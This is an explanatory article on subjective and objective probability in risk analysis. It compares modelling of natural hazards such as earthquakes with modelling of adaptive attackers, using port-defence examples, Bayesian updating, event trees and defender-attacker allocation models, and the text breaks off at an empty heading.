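# Subjective and objective probability in modelling risks from decision-making agents

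## What do subjective and objective probability mean in a risk model?

Risk analysis means estimating what harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers developed much of the method in the 1970s, and governments have since applied it to sabotage and terrorism. A port authority's analysts may therefore have to estimate both the probability that an earthquake will damage the port next year and the probability that a particular armed group will attack it that year.

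The answer to both questions could be 2 percent, but the events differ. An earthquake is a stochastic hazard, a source of harm that makes no choices and responds to human precautions only physically, if at all. The armed group is an agent that chooses what to do based on its aims and what it knows, which may include how the port has protected itself. Whether "2 percent" can mean the same thing in both answers depends on what a probability is, which people have debated for at least two hundred years.

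### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. The risk is the complete list of triplets. For the port, one triplet might be (strong earthquake, 0.5 percent, main quay out of use for a year). Analysts often find the scenarios with event trees, diagrams that start from one mishap and branch wherever a safeguard may hold or fail. The last triplet covers everything nobody has thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick proposed estimating its probability partly from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites their definition of risk when she describes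 what a quantitative risk analysis has to compute.

Many people learn to define risk as probability times consequence, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this was misleading. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, yet few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the whole list of scenarios, with the probability and damage of each. An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage.

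Kaplan and Garrick also told a story about a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for the post was of course not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. They concluded that risk is relative to the observer, and that an "absolute" risk turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. That conclusion follows only under one of several competing views of what $p_i$ stands for.

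### Frequencies, chances and degrees of belief

Under the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, a probability is never negative, something certain has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules determine how probabilities combine but not what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the possible interpretations, and a risk model needs three of them.

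On the frequency reading, the probability of a damaging earthquake is the proportion of years in which one occurs. Anybody with a good enough record can count it. The trouble is the single case. A coin that someone tosses exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and next year at the port will likewise happen once. Some frequentists therefore turned to the proportion that would emerge in an endless series of trials. But nobody ever observes an endless series, and a finite record, strictly speaking, puts no limit at all on where such a series would settle. Richard von Mises, who developed this version most fully, accepted the price: he held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. (A frequentist must also decide which class of past cases to count in, and different classes give different answers.)

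Other philosophers treat probability as chance, a property of the physical situation itself. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and on this view the number describes a tendency, or propensity, of that atom, even if it is the only one in the world. The view applies to single events, but it does little to explain what a propensity is, and critics object that no experiment could test a claim about the propensity on one occasion. The philosopher David Lewis tried to make chance less mysterious by defining chances as the probabilities in whichever theory of the world best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with everything that actually happens. But what actually happens can mislead us about the chances, since a coin with any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1 could land heads nine times in ten tosses.

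Frequencies and chances are both *objective* probabilities, because they are features of the world that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A *subjective* probability is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly a particular person with particular information expects something. Kaplan and Garrick explained the scale with a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 20 or lower. Giving an attack a probability of 0.02 means being exactly that confident that it will happen. Subjective probabilities can apply to a single event, because a person can be more or less confident about anything. But people are confident of all sorts of things for all sorts of reasons, and psychologists have documented how badly their confidence can violate the probability axioms, so a risk analyst needs a reason to care about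 such numbers.

### Betting prices and the sure loss

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic account of subjective probability in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently a few years later. Both tied belief to action. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if the group attacks the port next year and nothing otherwise. An analyst's degree of belief in the attack is the price, as a fraction of the dollar, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 2 cents, her probability is 0.02.

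Suppose the analyst's prices are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. If the statement is that the group attacks, the analyst pays 51 cents for a ticket on "attack" and 51 cents for a ticket on "no attack", for a total of 1.02 dollars. Exactly one ticket will pay one dollar, so she loses 2 cents whatever the group does. If she priced each ticket at 49 cents, a bookmaker could buy both from her for 98 cents and collect the dollar, which would also leave her 2 cents down. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to one dollar, as the axioms require.

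Philosophers call a set of bets like this, which one side is certain to lose, a Dutch book. It is a theorem that anyone whose prices violate the axioms is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, which is that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called degrees of belief that pass this test *coherent*.

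People disagree about how much this proves. The analyst could decline to bet. Or the bookmaker could mistakenly take the wrong side of every trade, and her incoherence would then guarantee her a profit; the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the idea that incoherence is wrong because it will cost money. A remark of Ramsey's points to a better reading, in which the loss is a symptom of the analyst valuing the same thing in two ways. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, her choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered to her, which would be absurd. For example, two tickets that together always pay a dollar are equivalent to a dollar, but an incoherent analyst may value them differently.

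Betting prices are also an imperfect measure of belief. People bluff, a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a bet can affect the event itself, as when a person stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight and then lies awake because of it. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not she ever trades at it.

### What coherence leaves open

Two analysts read the same file on the armed group. The first gives an attack a probability of 0.001 and no attack 0.999, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both are coherent, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against just one of them. A bookmaker who deals with both can buy a ticket that pays $1 if there is an attack from the first for a tenth of a cent, sell it to the second for 60 cents, and keep the difference whatever happens. This profit comes from the analysts' disagreement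 and doesn't require either of them to be inconsistent. Coherence in degrees of belief is roughly like consistency in plain assertions, and coherent probabilities can be wildly out of line with events, just as a consistent story can be false.

De Finetti and his followers add a rule for learning called *conditionalization*. When a person becomes certain of some evidence $E$ and of nothing stronger, her new probability for $X$ should equal her old probability for $X$ given $E$. The rule puts no limit on her initial probabilities. Ramsey went further and asked what degree of belief would be best for a man who habitually takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He answered that in general it would be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Forecasters now call the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur *calibration*. One can check it only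 by comparing the probabilities with outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick also wanted agreement. They quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability describes a state of knowledge, but that any two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. They therefore called their measure of risk "objective" in one sense, because it depends on the evidence and not on anyone's personality. This claim is much stronger than coherence, because it requires a rule that turns any body of evidence into a single starting probability. The best-known candidate is the principle of indifference (spreading belief equally over the possibilities when there is no reason to favour one), but it is disputed. De Finetti's main theorem shows why the claim does little harm where data are plentiful.

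### Two bridges between belief and the world

A safety engineer who says that a pump fails on 1 percent of demands seems to be describing a property of the pump. De Finetti thought he could explain such statements without assuming that the pump has an objective probability of failure. He started from a judgement he called *exchangeability*, which is that the order of a series of events carries no information. An engineer who judges ten tests exchangeable gives the same probability to every sequence with exactly one failure, whether the failure comes first, last or in between. She should not make this judgement if the pump is wearing out, because failures are then more likely in later tests.

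De Finetti proved that if she would hold to the judgement for a series of any length, her degrees of belief have a particular form. They are the same as if the pump had some fixed but unknown failure rate $\theta$, the tests were independent of one another given that rate, and she had spread her belief over the possible values of $\theta$. In symbols, her probability for any particular sequence of $n$ tests that contains $k$ failures is

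$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, dF(\theta),$$

where $F$ describes how her belief is spread. So she can reason as though there were an objective rate to discover, although all she began with was a symmetry in her own opinions.

The same result shows how a test record constrains belief. If an engineer starts with her belief spread evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, then after $k$ failures in $n$ tests, her probability that the next test fails is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Her colleague starts with a fairly firm suspicion that the rate is near one half, and his probability is $(k+5)/(n+10)$. After 1 failure in 8 tests, their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.33, because with a short record they depend heavily on the starting opinions. After 10 failures in 998 tests, they are 0.011 and 0.015, both close to the observed frequency. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability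 with connecting frequency and degree of belief, and with making the subjective view respectable among statisticians.

Lewis built a second bridge, for people who do believe in objective chances. His Principal Principle, from 1980, is a rule about what to believe on learning a chance:

$$C(A \mid ch(A) = x) = x.$$

Here $C$ is a reasonable person's degree of belief at the very start of inquiry and $ch(A)$ is the objective chance of $A$. If all she knows about a radium atom is that its chance of decaying this year is 0.0004, she should believe to degree 0.0004 that it will. The restriction to the start of inquiry excludes evidence that bears on the outcome other than through its chance. For example, someone who has already seen a fair coin land heads should not still believe to degree one half that it did. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) points out that betting arguments support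 this rule as well as the axioms and conditionalization.

Usually nobody knows the chance. An engineer might think it 30 percent likely that a pump's chance of failure is 0.01, and 70 percent likely that it is 0.001. By Lewis's rule, the engineer's degree of belief that the pump will fail should then be 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0037. This is an average of the possible chances, weighted by belief, and it has the same form as de Finetti's integral for a single test, although Lewis and de Finetti disagreed about whether $\theta$ refers to a real property of the pump.

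### Variation and ignorance

Averages of this kind combine two types of uncertainty, which risk analysts call *aleatory* and *epistemic*. They attribute aleatory uncertainty to variation in the world, such as the varying successes and failures of a pump whose failure rate is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to lack of knowledge, such as doubt about what a pump's failure rate is.

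Separating subjective from objective probability matters because an analyst can give two events the same probability and still respond differently to evidence about them. Suppose she has tested one coin exhaustively and knows it is fair, but knows nothing about the bias of a second coin and spreads her belief evenly over its possible values. Her probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her probability stays at one half for the first coin but rises to 11/12 for the second, by the formula given above for failures.

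Kaplan and Garrick built this into their definition of risk, though in different terms. They thought the objectivists and the subjectivists were both right but used one name for two different things. So they reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know how often a scenario would occur then replaces the single $p_i$ in her triplet with a curve that shows how her belief is spread over the possible frequencies. She draws a family of risk curves instead of one, and can say, for instance, that she is 90 percent confident that damage above a certain level would occur no more often than once in ten thousand years.

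Their example was the rate at which the turbine trips (shuts itself down) at one power plant. The starting curve comes from general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, and is then updated with the plant's own history using Bayes' theorem, the formula behind conditionalization. More years of data narrow the curve but don't make the turbine itself behave more regularly.

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer whose 1978 article on the "subjectivistic viewpoint" Kaplan and Garrick cite as one of their foundations, held that every probability in a safety study is a degree of belief, so aleatory probabilities are as subjective as epistemic ones. When an engineer says that a pump fails at random at a certain rate, she has adopted a model. Her aleatory probabilities are her degrees of belief about whether the pump will fail on the next demand, assuming the model and its rate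 are correct. Her epistemic probabilities are her degrees of belief about the rate and the model themselves. The line between the two is drawn for convenience and moves when she changes the model. For example, most textbooks treat a coin toss as aleatory, but someone who could measure the throw precisely enough might treat it as a problem in mechanics.

In *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*, the economist and game theorist John Harsanyi (1983) called for a decision theory that admits both subjective and objective probabilities and supplies rational criteria for choosing starting probabilities. Coherence alone doesn't settle that choice, so such criteria would give the analysts at 0.001 and 0.6 a basis other than taste for debating their estimates.

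For pumps and turbines, the two sides disagree mostly about words, because they use the same records and report the same curves. The disagreement starts to matter when there is no long series of similar trials. Someone who accepts objective probabilities then has to say whether the event has one, and what facts about the world make it so. Apostolakis doesn't have to answer that question, but he has to defend his number as a judgement, without appealing to a physical quantity. The earthquake is also less clearly a case of objective probability than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a forecast of a major earthquake in California to illustrate probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, and uses a radium atom to illustrate physical chance.

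### Expected utility

Risk estimates exist to inform choices, which requires utilities as well as probabilities. *Utility* is a number for how much a particular decision maker values an outcome, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. It need not correspond to money. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under the standard theory, the decision maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

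Suppose the port authority sets the utility of a quiet year at 0 and that of a successful attack at −100. A barrier would lower utility by 1 and cut the loss from an attack from 100 to 20. Suppose also that an attack has a probability of 0.02 with or without the barrier.

- No barrier: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2.
- Barrier: 0.02 × (−21) + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.4.

The barrier is the better choice unless the probability of attack is below 0.0125. The analyst who puts it at 0.001 and the analyst who puts it at 0.6 would therefore give the authority opposite advice, even though both reason correctly from coherent opinions.

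The calculation also runs backwards, which is how Ramsey, and later the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, freed degrees of belief from the bookmaker. If a person is indifferent between having $A$ for certain and a gamble that gives her $B$ if $X$ happens and $C$ if it does not, then her degree of belief in $X$ must be

$$P(X) = \frac{u(A) - u(C)}{u(B) - u(C)},$$

where $u$ stands for utility. A port director who is exactly indifferent between a certain loss of 2 units and going without a barrier for the year reveals a probability of (−2 − 0)/(−100 − 0), or 0.02. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility with one definite set of probabilities. Critics reply that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, which contain no probabilities at all, and ask why this description should be the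 privileged one.

Kaplan and Garrick were wary of the last step for a more practical reason. They wrote that an analyst can always reduce a family of risk curves to one expected utility, but loses a great deal of information by doing so. They wondered whether it would be better to show the decision-makers the curves for two designs side by side, state the difference in price, and ask whether the safer design is worth the money.

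## How does a hazard that chooses differ from one that does not?

The port authority's barrier calculation used the same probability of attack, 0.02, with and without the barrier. That assumption would be safe for an earthquake, because nothing the port builds changes how often earthquakes occur. But an armed group might see the barrier and give up, or attack something else. The easiest way to find out how much this matters is to model the earthquake first and then check which parts of the model still work when the source of harm can choose.

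### Estimating an earthquake rate

The simplest model of a recurring hazard is the *Poisson process*. It has one parameter, a rate $\lambda$ of events per year. It assumes that the rate never changes and that what happens in one period tells you nothing about the next, once you know the rate. The probability of exactly $n$ events in $t$ years is then

$$P(n) = \frac{(\lambda t)^n e^{-\lambda t}}{n!}.$$

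Setting $n$ to 0 gives the probability of no events, $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the probability of at least one event is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$.

The port's analyst doesn't know $\lambda$. As Kaplan and Garrick did for turbine trips, she can start with a curve over the possible rates and update it with the port's own record. The *gamma distribution* is a convenient family of curves. Its height at $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, where $a$ is the shape and $b$ is an exposure in years. The curve roughly describes the beliefs of someone who has seen $a$ events in $b$ years, and its mean is $a/b$. Suppose she looks at comparable ports and chooses a shape of 2 and an exposure of 40 years, which gives a mean of 0.05 damaging earthquakes a year.

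Her own port has had one damaging earthquake in 60 years. For any given rate, the probability of that record is proportional to $\lambda e^{-60\lambda}$. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply this by her starting curve:

$$\lambda e^{-40\lambda} \times \lambda e^{-60\lambda} = \lambda^2 e^{-100\lambda}.$$

She adds the events to the shape and the years to the exposure, which gives another gamma curve, with shape 3 and 100 years of exposure. Its mean is 3/100, or 0.03 a year, between her starting mean of 0.05 and the port's raw frequency of about 0.017. She was 90 percent confident at the start that the rate was between about 0.009 and 0.12, and that range is now 0.008 to 0.063, so the record has mostly ruled out the high rates.

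To get a probability for the next ten years, she averages the chance of a quiet decade over the whole curve. For a gamma curve this comes to $(100/110)^3$, or 0.75, which leaves about a 25 percent chance of at least one damaging earthquake. If she had treated the rate as known to be 0.03, she would have got 26 percent. The difference is larger over a century, where averaging over the curve gives 88 percent and a known rate of 0.03 gives 95 percent.

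### Following one earthquake through the port

A rate for earthquakes is not yet a risk estimate, because most earthquakes don't end in disaster. *Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) breaks an accident into a series of events, gives each a probability and combines them, usually with event trees. Suppose a damaging earthquake breaks the port's fuel pipeline with probability 0.2, and an automatic valve that should then close fails with probability 0.1. The tree has three ends:

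- The pipeline holds: 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 a year.
- The pipeline breaks and the valve closes: 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0054 a year.
- The pipeline breaks and the valve stays open: 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006 a year, or about once in 1,700 years.

Each end supplies the scenario and the likelihood for one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and an engineer adds the damage. The method is attractive because the analyst can estimate how often a major spill would happen, even though nobody at the port has ever seen one, using parts that engineers can study separately.

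The multiplication works only if each probability takes account of everything earlier on the branch. The valve might fail one time in a hundred in routine tests, but those tests are done when there is no earthquake, and an earthquake strong enough to break the pipeline may also jam the valve. If the valve fails one time in ten after such an earthquake, an analyst who uses the test figure will underestimate the probability of a large spill by a factor of ten.

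### The judgements inside an "objective" model

Even this analysis, which looks about as objective as risk analysis gets, depends on the analyst's judgement. The record of one event in 60 years is a fact, but she decided what counted as "damaging" and which ports were comparable, and she chose the starting curve. As with the pump tests, the starting curve has a lot of influence when the record is short. A colleague who began with a shape of 4 and the same 40 years would now put the chance of an event in ten years at 38 percent instead of 25.

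The model also assumes that the mechanism is stable. If it changes, past years are a poor guide to future ones. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, calls natural-hazard analysis reasonably mature but warns that climate change, urbanization and new construction can make its historical data less reliable. Woo points out in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, a paper written for the insurance industry soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that great earthquakes don't fit the Poisson process either. A great earthquake changes the state of the fault, which needs time to build up strain again.

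The years also have to be exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. If the port rebuilt its quays halfway through the record, the analyst shouldn't treat damage before and after the rebuilding as interchangeable evidence.

Finally, the hazard must not respond to defences, except physically. A wall along one bank of a river can push floodwater onto the other bank. But an engineer can use the shape of the land to work out where the water will go, and publishing her prediction won't change where it goes.

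The real difference between attacks and earthquakes is that an attacker can look for the weakest target, not that there is less data on attacks. Some natural hazards also lack data. The National Research Council gives the example of the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California, which has about 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees, mostly from the late nineteenth century, and supplies the aqueduct that carries 60 percent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. An earthquake could breach many kilometres of levee and let in salt water from the bay. If this happened after the spring snowmelt, it might be nine months before water flowed south again. Nothing like it has ever happened, so there is no adequate record from which to estimate the risk, and the council says that analysing it has much in common with analysing terrorism.

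People choose to commit burglary, yet insurers price it from past claims. Woo allows that minor terrorist acts may also occur haphazardly. When many agents act separately, their individual reasons can average out to a fairly steady rate, so a frequency model may work quite well for the total. It works less well for a single house with a new lock, or for a small group planning one large attack.

### What an agent adds

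An agent can observe its target and adapt. An armed group can study the port's fences, watch the guards change shift or read what the authority has published, and then change its plan in response. The National Research Council describes terrorism as an open system, in which almost anybody can take part and people can use things in ways their designers never intended, such as using an aircraft as a weapon. This is a problem for event trees, because the analyst has to draw the branches in advance.

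*Deterrence* occurs when an attacker refrains because the defence, or the prospect of punishment, makes the attack seem not worth attempting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) observes that deterrence has no role in PRA for safety systems. *Displacement* occurs when an attacker moves to another target or method after the defender protects the first. The National Research Council concludes that analysts tend to overstate how much a defence achieves if they ignore displacement, and to understate it if they ignore deterrence.

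The barrier example shows both errors. With the probability of attack fixed at 0.02, having no barrier was worth −2 and building one was worth −1.4. If the barrier halves the probability of attack by deterring the group, building it is worth −1 + 0.01 × (−20), or −1.2, so the original calculation undervalued it. But if the authority also runs an unprotected ferry terminal, where a successful attack would have a value of −90, and the group attacks that instead, building the barrier is worth −1 + 0.02 × (−90), or −2.8, which is worse than building nothing.

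Woo cites an engineers' saying that an earthquake will expose the weakest link in a building, but he adds that the pattern of earthquakes across a region doesn't shift to hit the weakest building. Natural hazards are also tied to features such as faults and coastlines, while terrorists can travel. Woo compares terrorist activity to water following the path of least resistance, because terrorists favour the targets and weapons with the fewest obstacles to success.

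How strongly real attackers adapt is an empirical question. In *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, RAND, an American policy research institute, used open historical data on how al-Qa'ida and associated groups had responded to defences to infer which kinds of adaptation they preferred. It also coded posts from jihadist message boards and a small selection of seized documents to identify what drove the attackers' decisions. This evidence gives an analyst a better basis than simply assuming that attackers always find the weak spot, although a group's past preferences become a poorer guide if its aims change.

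An agent also picks its moment. Woo argues that a spectacular attack leads to tighter security, so the attackers have a reason to lie low until people relax. His simplest model of this has two states. While security is lax, major attacks succeed at a rate of $u$ a year. Each success brings in strict security, under which no major attack succeeds, and strict security lapses at a rate of $w$ a year. A full cycle takes $1/u$ years of lax security and $1/w$ years of strict security on average, and contains one successful attack. The long-run rate of successful attacks is therefore

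$$\frac{1}{1/u + 1/w} = \frac{uw}{u+w}.$$

If $u$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.25, a cycle lasts 2 + 4 = 6 years. A government that keeps security strict for twice as long stretches the cycle to ten years. Under a Poisson process with the same long-run rate, the month after an attack would be as dangerous as any other, whereas in Woo's model it is the safest. Woo offers the model as an illustration and doesn't fit it to a record of attacks, but it shows that an analyst could have the right average rate and still badly misjudge the risk in a particular year.

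### The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula

Security analysts often summarize the risk of an attack as

$$\text{Risk} = T \times V \times C,$$

where the *threat* $T$ is the probability of an attack, the *vulnerability* $V$ is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and the *consequence* $C$ is the loss if it succeeds. The formula is a very short event tree followed by an expected loss. It carries over directly from natural hazards. For the pipeline, $T$ is approximately 0.03, the yearly rate of damaging earthquakes, and $V$ is the 0.2 probability that one of them breaks the pipe. If a break costs \$50 million, the expected loss is \$300,000 a year. Strengthening the pipe so that $V$ falls to 0.1 cuts the expected loss to \$150,000, and $T$ stays where it was.

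An attacker looks for targets where vulnerability ($V$) and consequence ($C$) are high, as the National Research Council says, so the probability of attack ($T$) changes as the defender protects potential targets. The council concludes that one can still write risk as some function of $T$, $V$ and $C$, but can't evaluate it by estimating the three separately and multiplying them.

The effect is easier to see with several targets. Label them $i = 1, 2, \dots$ and let the probability of attack on each depend on how vulnerable all of them are. Total risk is the sum of $T_i V_i C_i$, and a small change in the vulnerability of the first target changes it at the rate

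$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial V_1} = T_1 C_1 + \sum_i \frac{\partial T_i}{\partial V_1} V_i C_i.$$

An analysis with fixed attack probabilities includes only $T_1 C_1$ and omits the sum, which covers everything the attacker does in response. Protecting the first target makes attacks on it less likely, which is a further benefit, but may make attacks on the other targets more likely, which is a harm. The sum can therefore be positive or negative. For an earthquake, every term in the sum is zero, because protecting a target does not change the probability of an earthquake.

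The attacker's choice of timing also affects $V$. Suppose guards are on duty every second night, and an attack would succeed with probability 0.1 when they are there and 0.5 when they aren't. An attacker who picks nights at random succeeds with the average probability, 0.3, while one who waits for the guards to leave succeeds with probability 0.5. The formula is still strictly correct, because $V$ is the probability of success given that an attack happens, which is 0.5 for the attacker who waits. But the analyst can't get that number by inspecting the port on an average night.

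Other parts of the analysis carry over better from natural hazards to attacks. The National Research Council sees little difference in principle between working out what wind or ground shaking does to a building and working out what a blast does. Consequences are harder to estimate. The council found that the department's analyses tended to stop at deaths, physical damage, first-order economic effects and sometimes injuries, and that wider social and psychological effects might matter more. In 1995 the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, and about 600 died in five days of unseasonable heat in Chicago. The council remarks that many Americans remember where they were when they heard about the bombing but few recall the deaths in Chicago, and it treats this as a distortion in how the public sees risk. The distortion helps make a target attractive to a group that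 wants publicity, so the estimate of $T$ should account for it too.

One solution is to estimate a separate value of $T$ for each option the defender is considering, such as 0.02 without the barrier and 0.01 with it. This also follows Paté-Cornell's rule that a risk analysis should be independent of the decision maker's preferences, because the analyst can estimate both values without considering which option the authority prefers.

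### How the two kinds of analysis compare

The most direct comparison is in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), which compares the PRA that engineers apply to "uncertain hazards" (natural disasters and engineering failures) with the analysis that an intelligent adversary requires. Newswise's press release about the work, *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, reports the main differences. Historical data can support an estimate for a hazard, but may not give a valid one for an attack, because the adversary's intent and capability change. Analysts can narrow down how often and where a hazard will strike, while an adversary's targets depend on its goals and can differ greatly from one attack to the next. The defender's ability to influence events also differs, because attacks can take too many forms for anyone to realistically prepare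 for all of them.

Parnell and colleagues keep PRA for assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. They replace the fixed probability of the attacker's choice with a "defender-attacker-defender" model, in which the defender first decides how to prepare, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still determines outcomes such as whether the defender detects the attack and how much harm it does.

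Parnell and colleagues claim that treating the attacker's decision as an uncertain hazard can change which risks rank highest and may underestimate the total risk. Suppose three attacks would cause losses of 10, 20 and 90. Any set of probabilities over them gives an average loss of at most 90, but an attacker who wants to do the most damage will choose the one that causes 90. Fixed probabilities can still overestimate the risk if the analyst overestimates how likely the group is to attack at all, or if the group wants something other than maximum damage. They demonstrated their model on a bioterrorism problem with invented data. This shows that the two methods can disagree, but not how often they do in practice or which would have been more accurate.

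Other reviewers partly agreed. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, which examined the department's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, concluded that probabilistic event trees alone are not sufficient to model terrorism threats. The National Research Council also reported wide disagreement among specialists. Some, including Garrick and colleagues in 2004, argued that probabilistic methods could be extended to cover deliberate decisions. Others thought the older methods acceptable when the attack scenario was narrow enough. Many wanted models from game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices, but the council judged that these weren't yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

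The council also noted that some agents are more predictable than others. Military planners have modelled intelligent opponents for more than 60 years, which is easier because most national armies write down and rehearse their doctrine. A terrorist group's methods vary more, and a few people in hiding may choose the target. Intelligence reports rarely identify the attacker, target, technique and timing together, so analysts have to combine fragments into a scenario.

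It recommended that the department consider alternatives to *fixed* probabilities for the decisions of intelligent adversaries. These included game theory, but also Bayesian methods that revise the probability of attack as conditions and behaviour change. Parnell and colleagues took a stronger position in 2009, saying that assessing probabilities of attacker decisions "will not increase our security". Parnell's later work treats the matter more as a choice between modelling approaches. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, started from the premise that an analyst can represent a terrorist's decision either as something the defender is uncertain about or as a decision by the attacker. They applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers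 for radioactive material, to compare their assumptions and results.

### Spending the same budget against chance and against choice

The distinction also affects how a defender should allocate resources. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied how to divide a limited resource among sites threatened by either chance or a strategic opponent, assuming that each unit allocated to a site has the same effect as the last. They found that a defender facing chance should concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the highest impact, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both strategies differ from the common practice of dividing the resource proportionally.

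A port has two sites, worth 100 and 80, and 40 units of protection, each of which cuts the damage at its site by one. Exactly one site will be hit. Suppose first that chance decides which, and that it hits the more valuable site with probability 0.7. A unit of protection saves 0.7 on average at that site and 0.3 at the other, so all 40 units should go to the more valuable site. Expected damage is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66.

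Now suppose an attacker sees the defences and hits whichever site will suffer more. Putting everything on the first site leaves damages of 60 and 80, so the attacker hits the second and does 80 in damage. The defender should instead spend 20 units on the first site, which brings both down to 80, and divide the remaining 20 equally. This 30/10 split limits the damage to 70 whichever site the attacker hits.

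| Division of the 40 units | Expected damage if chance hits the first site with probability 0.7 | Damage if an attacker picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 66 | 80 |
| 30 and 10 | 70 | 70 |
| In proportion to value (about 22 and 18) | about 73 | about 78 |

In this example the proportional rule does worse than the 30/10 split in both columns. The gap between concentrating and spreading depends on every unit doing equal good. In reality the first fence probably helps more than the fifth, and with such diminishing returns a defender may want to spread her money against earthquakes too.

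The example also shows that an attacker with aims isn't necessarily strategic in the relevant sense. If a group picked its site before the port spent anything, had no idea what the port would do, and never looked again, the analyst could treat its choice as a fixed unknown. A probability of 0.7 for the first site would then support the same decision as it does for an earthquake. It no longer does so when the group's choice depends on the port's, because an observant group won't attack the first site if the port concentrates its protection there.

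Governments have to cover both kinds of risk from one budget. The popular "all-hazards" approach looks for protections that help in every kind of emergency. Zhuang and Bier (2007) objected that it doesn't explicitly consider how terrorists will respond and tends to favour emergency response over prevention. They proposed a model for balancing protection against the two kinds of risk, in which the attacker's effort depends on what the defender does.

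In the two-site example, the defender may be unsure which kind of opponent she has. Let $q$ be her probability that the attacker will see the defences and pick the site where an attack would do more damage. Otherwise, the first site is hit with probability 0.7 whatever she does. Concentrating the protection gives expected damage of $66(1-q) + 80q$, or $66 + 14q$, and the 30/10 split gives 70 in either case. She should therefore split the protection if $q$ is above 2/7 (about 29 percent).

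## Can a decision have an objective probability?

When the port's analyst gives an attack a probability of 0.02, she may only be reporting how strongly she expects it. Or she may think that the world fixes a correct number and that 0.02 is her estimate of it. Many people accept the second reading for earthquakes but reject it for attacks, because an attack depends on somebody's decision. Their argument has three premises:

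- The group decides only once whether to attack this port this year.
- That decision belongs to many classes of decision, and the frequency of attack differs between them.
- The group can change its policy, so past frequencies may not hold.

They conclude that no frequency is the probability of this decision.

### A decision made once

Any event happens only once if you describe it in enough detail, including next year's earthquake at the port. If happening only once were enough to rule out an objective probability for a decision, the earthquake wouldn't have one either. Von Mises accepted that one person's death has no probability, but few risk analysts would say the same of the earthquake.

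The premise does point to a real difference in the evidence. An engineer can test more pumps of the same make, and researchers can run some AI systems repeatedly from the same starting point, but nobody can return the leaders of an armed group to the same situation and let them decide again. Frequency evidence about their decision has to come from other decisions, by them or by other people, and the analyst has to choose which ones to count.

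### The reference class problem

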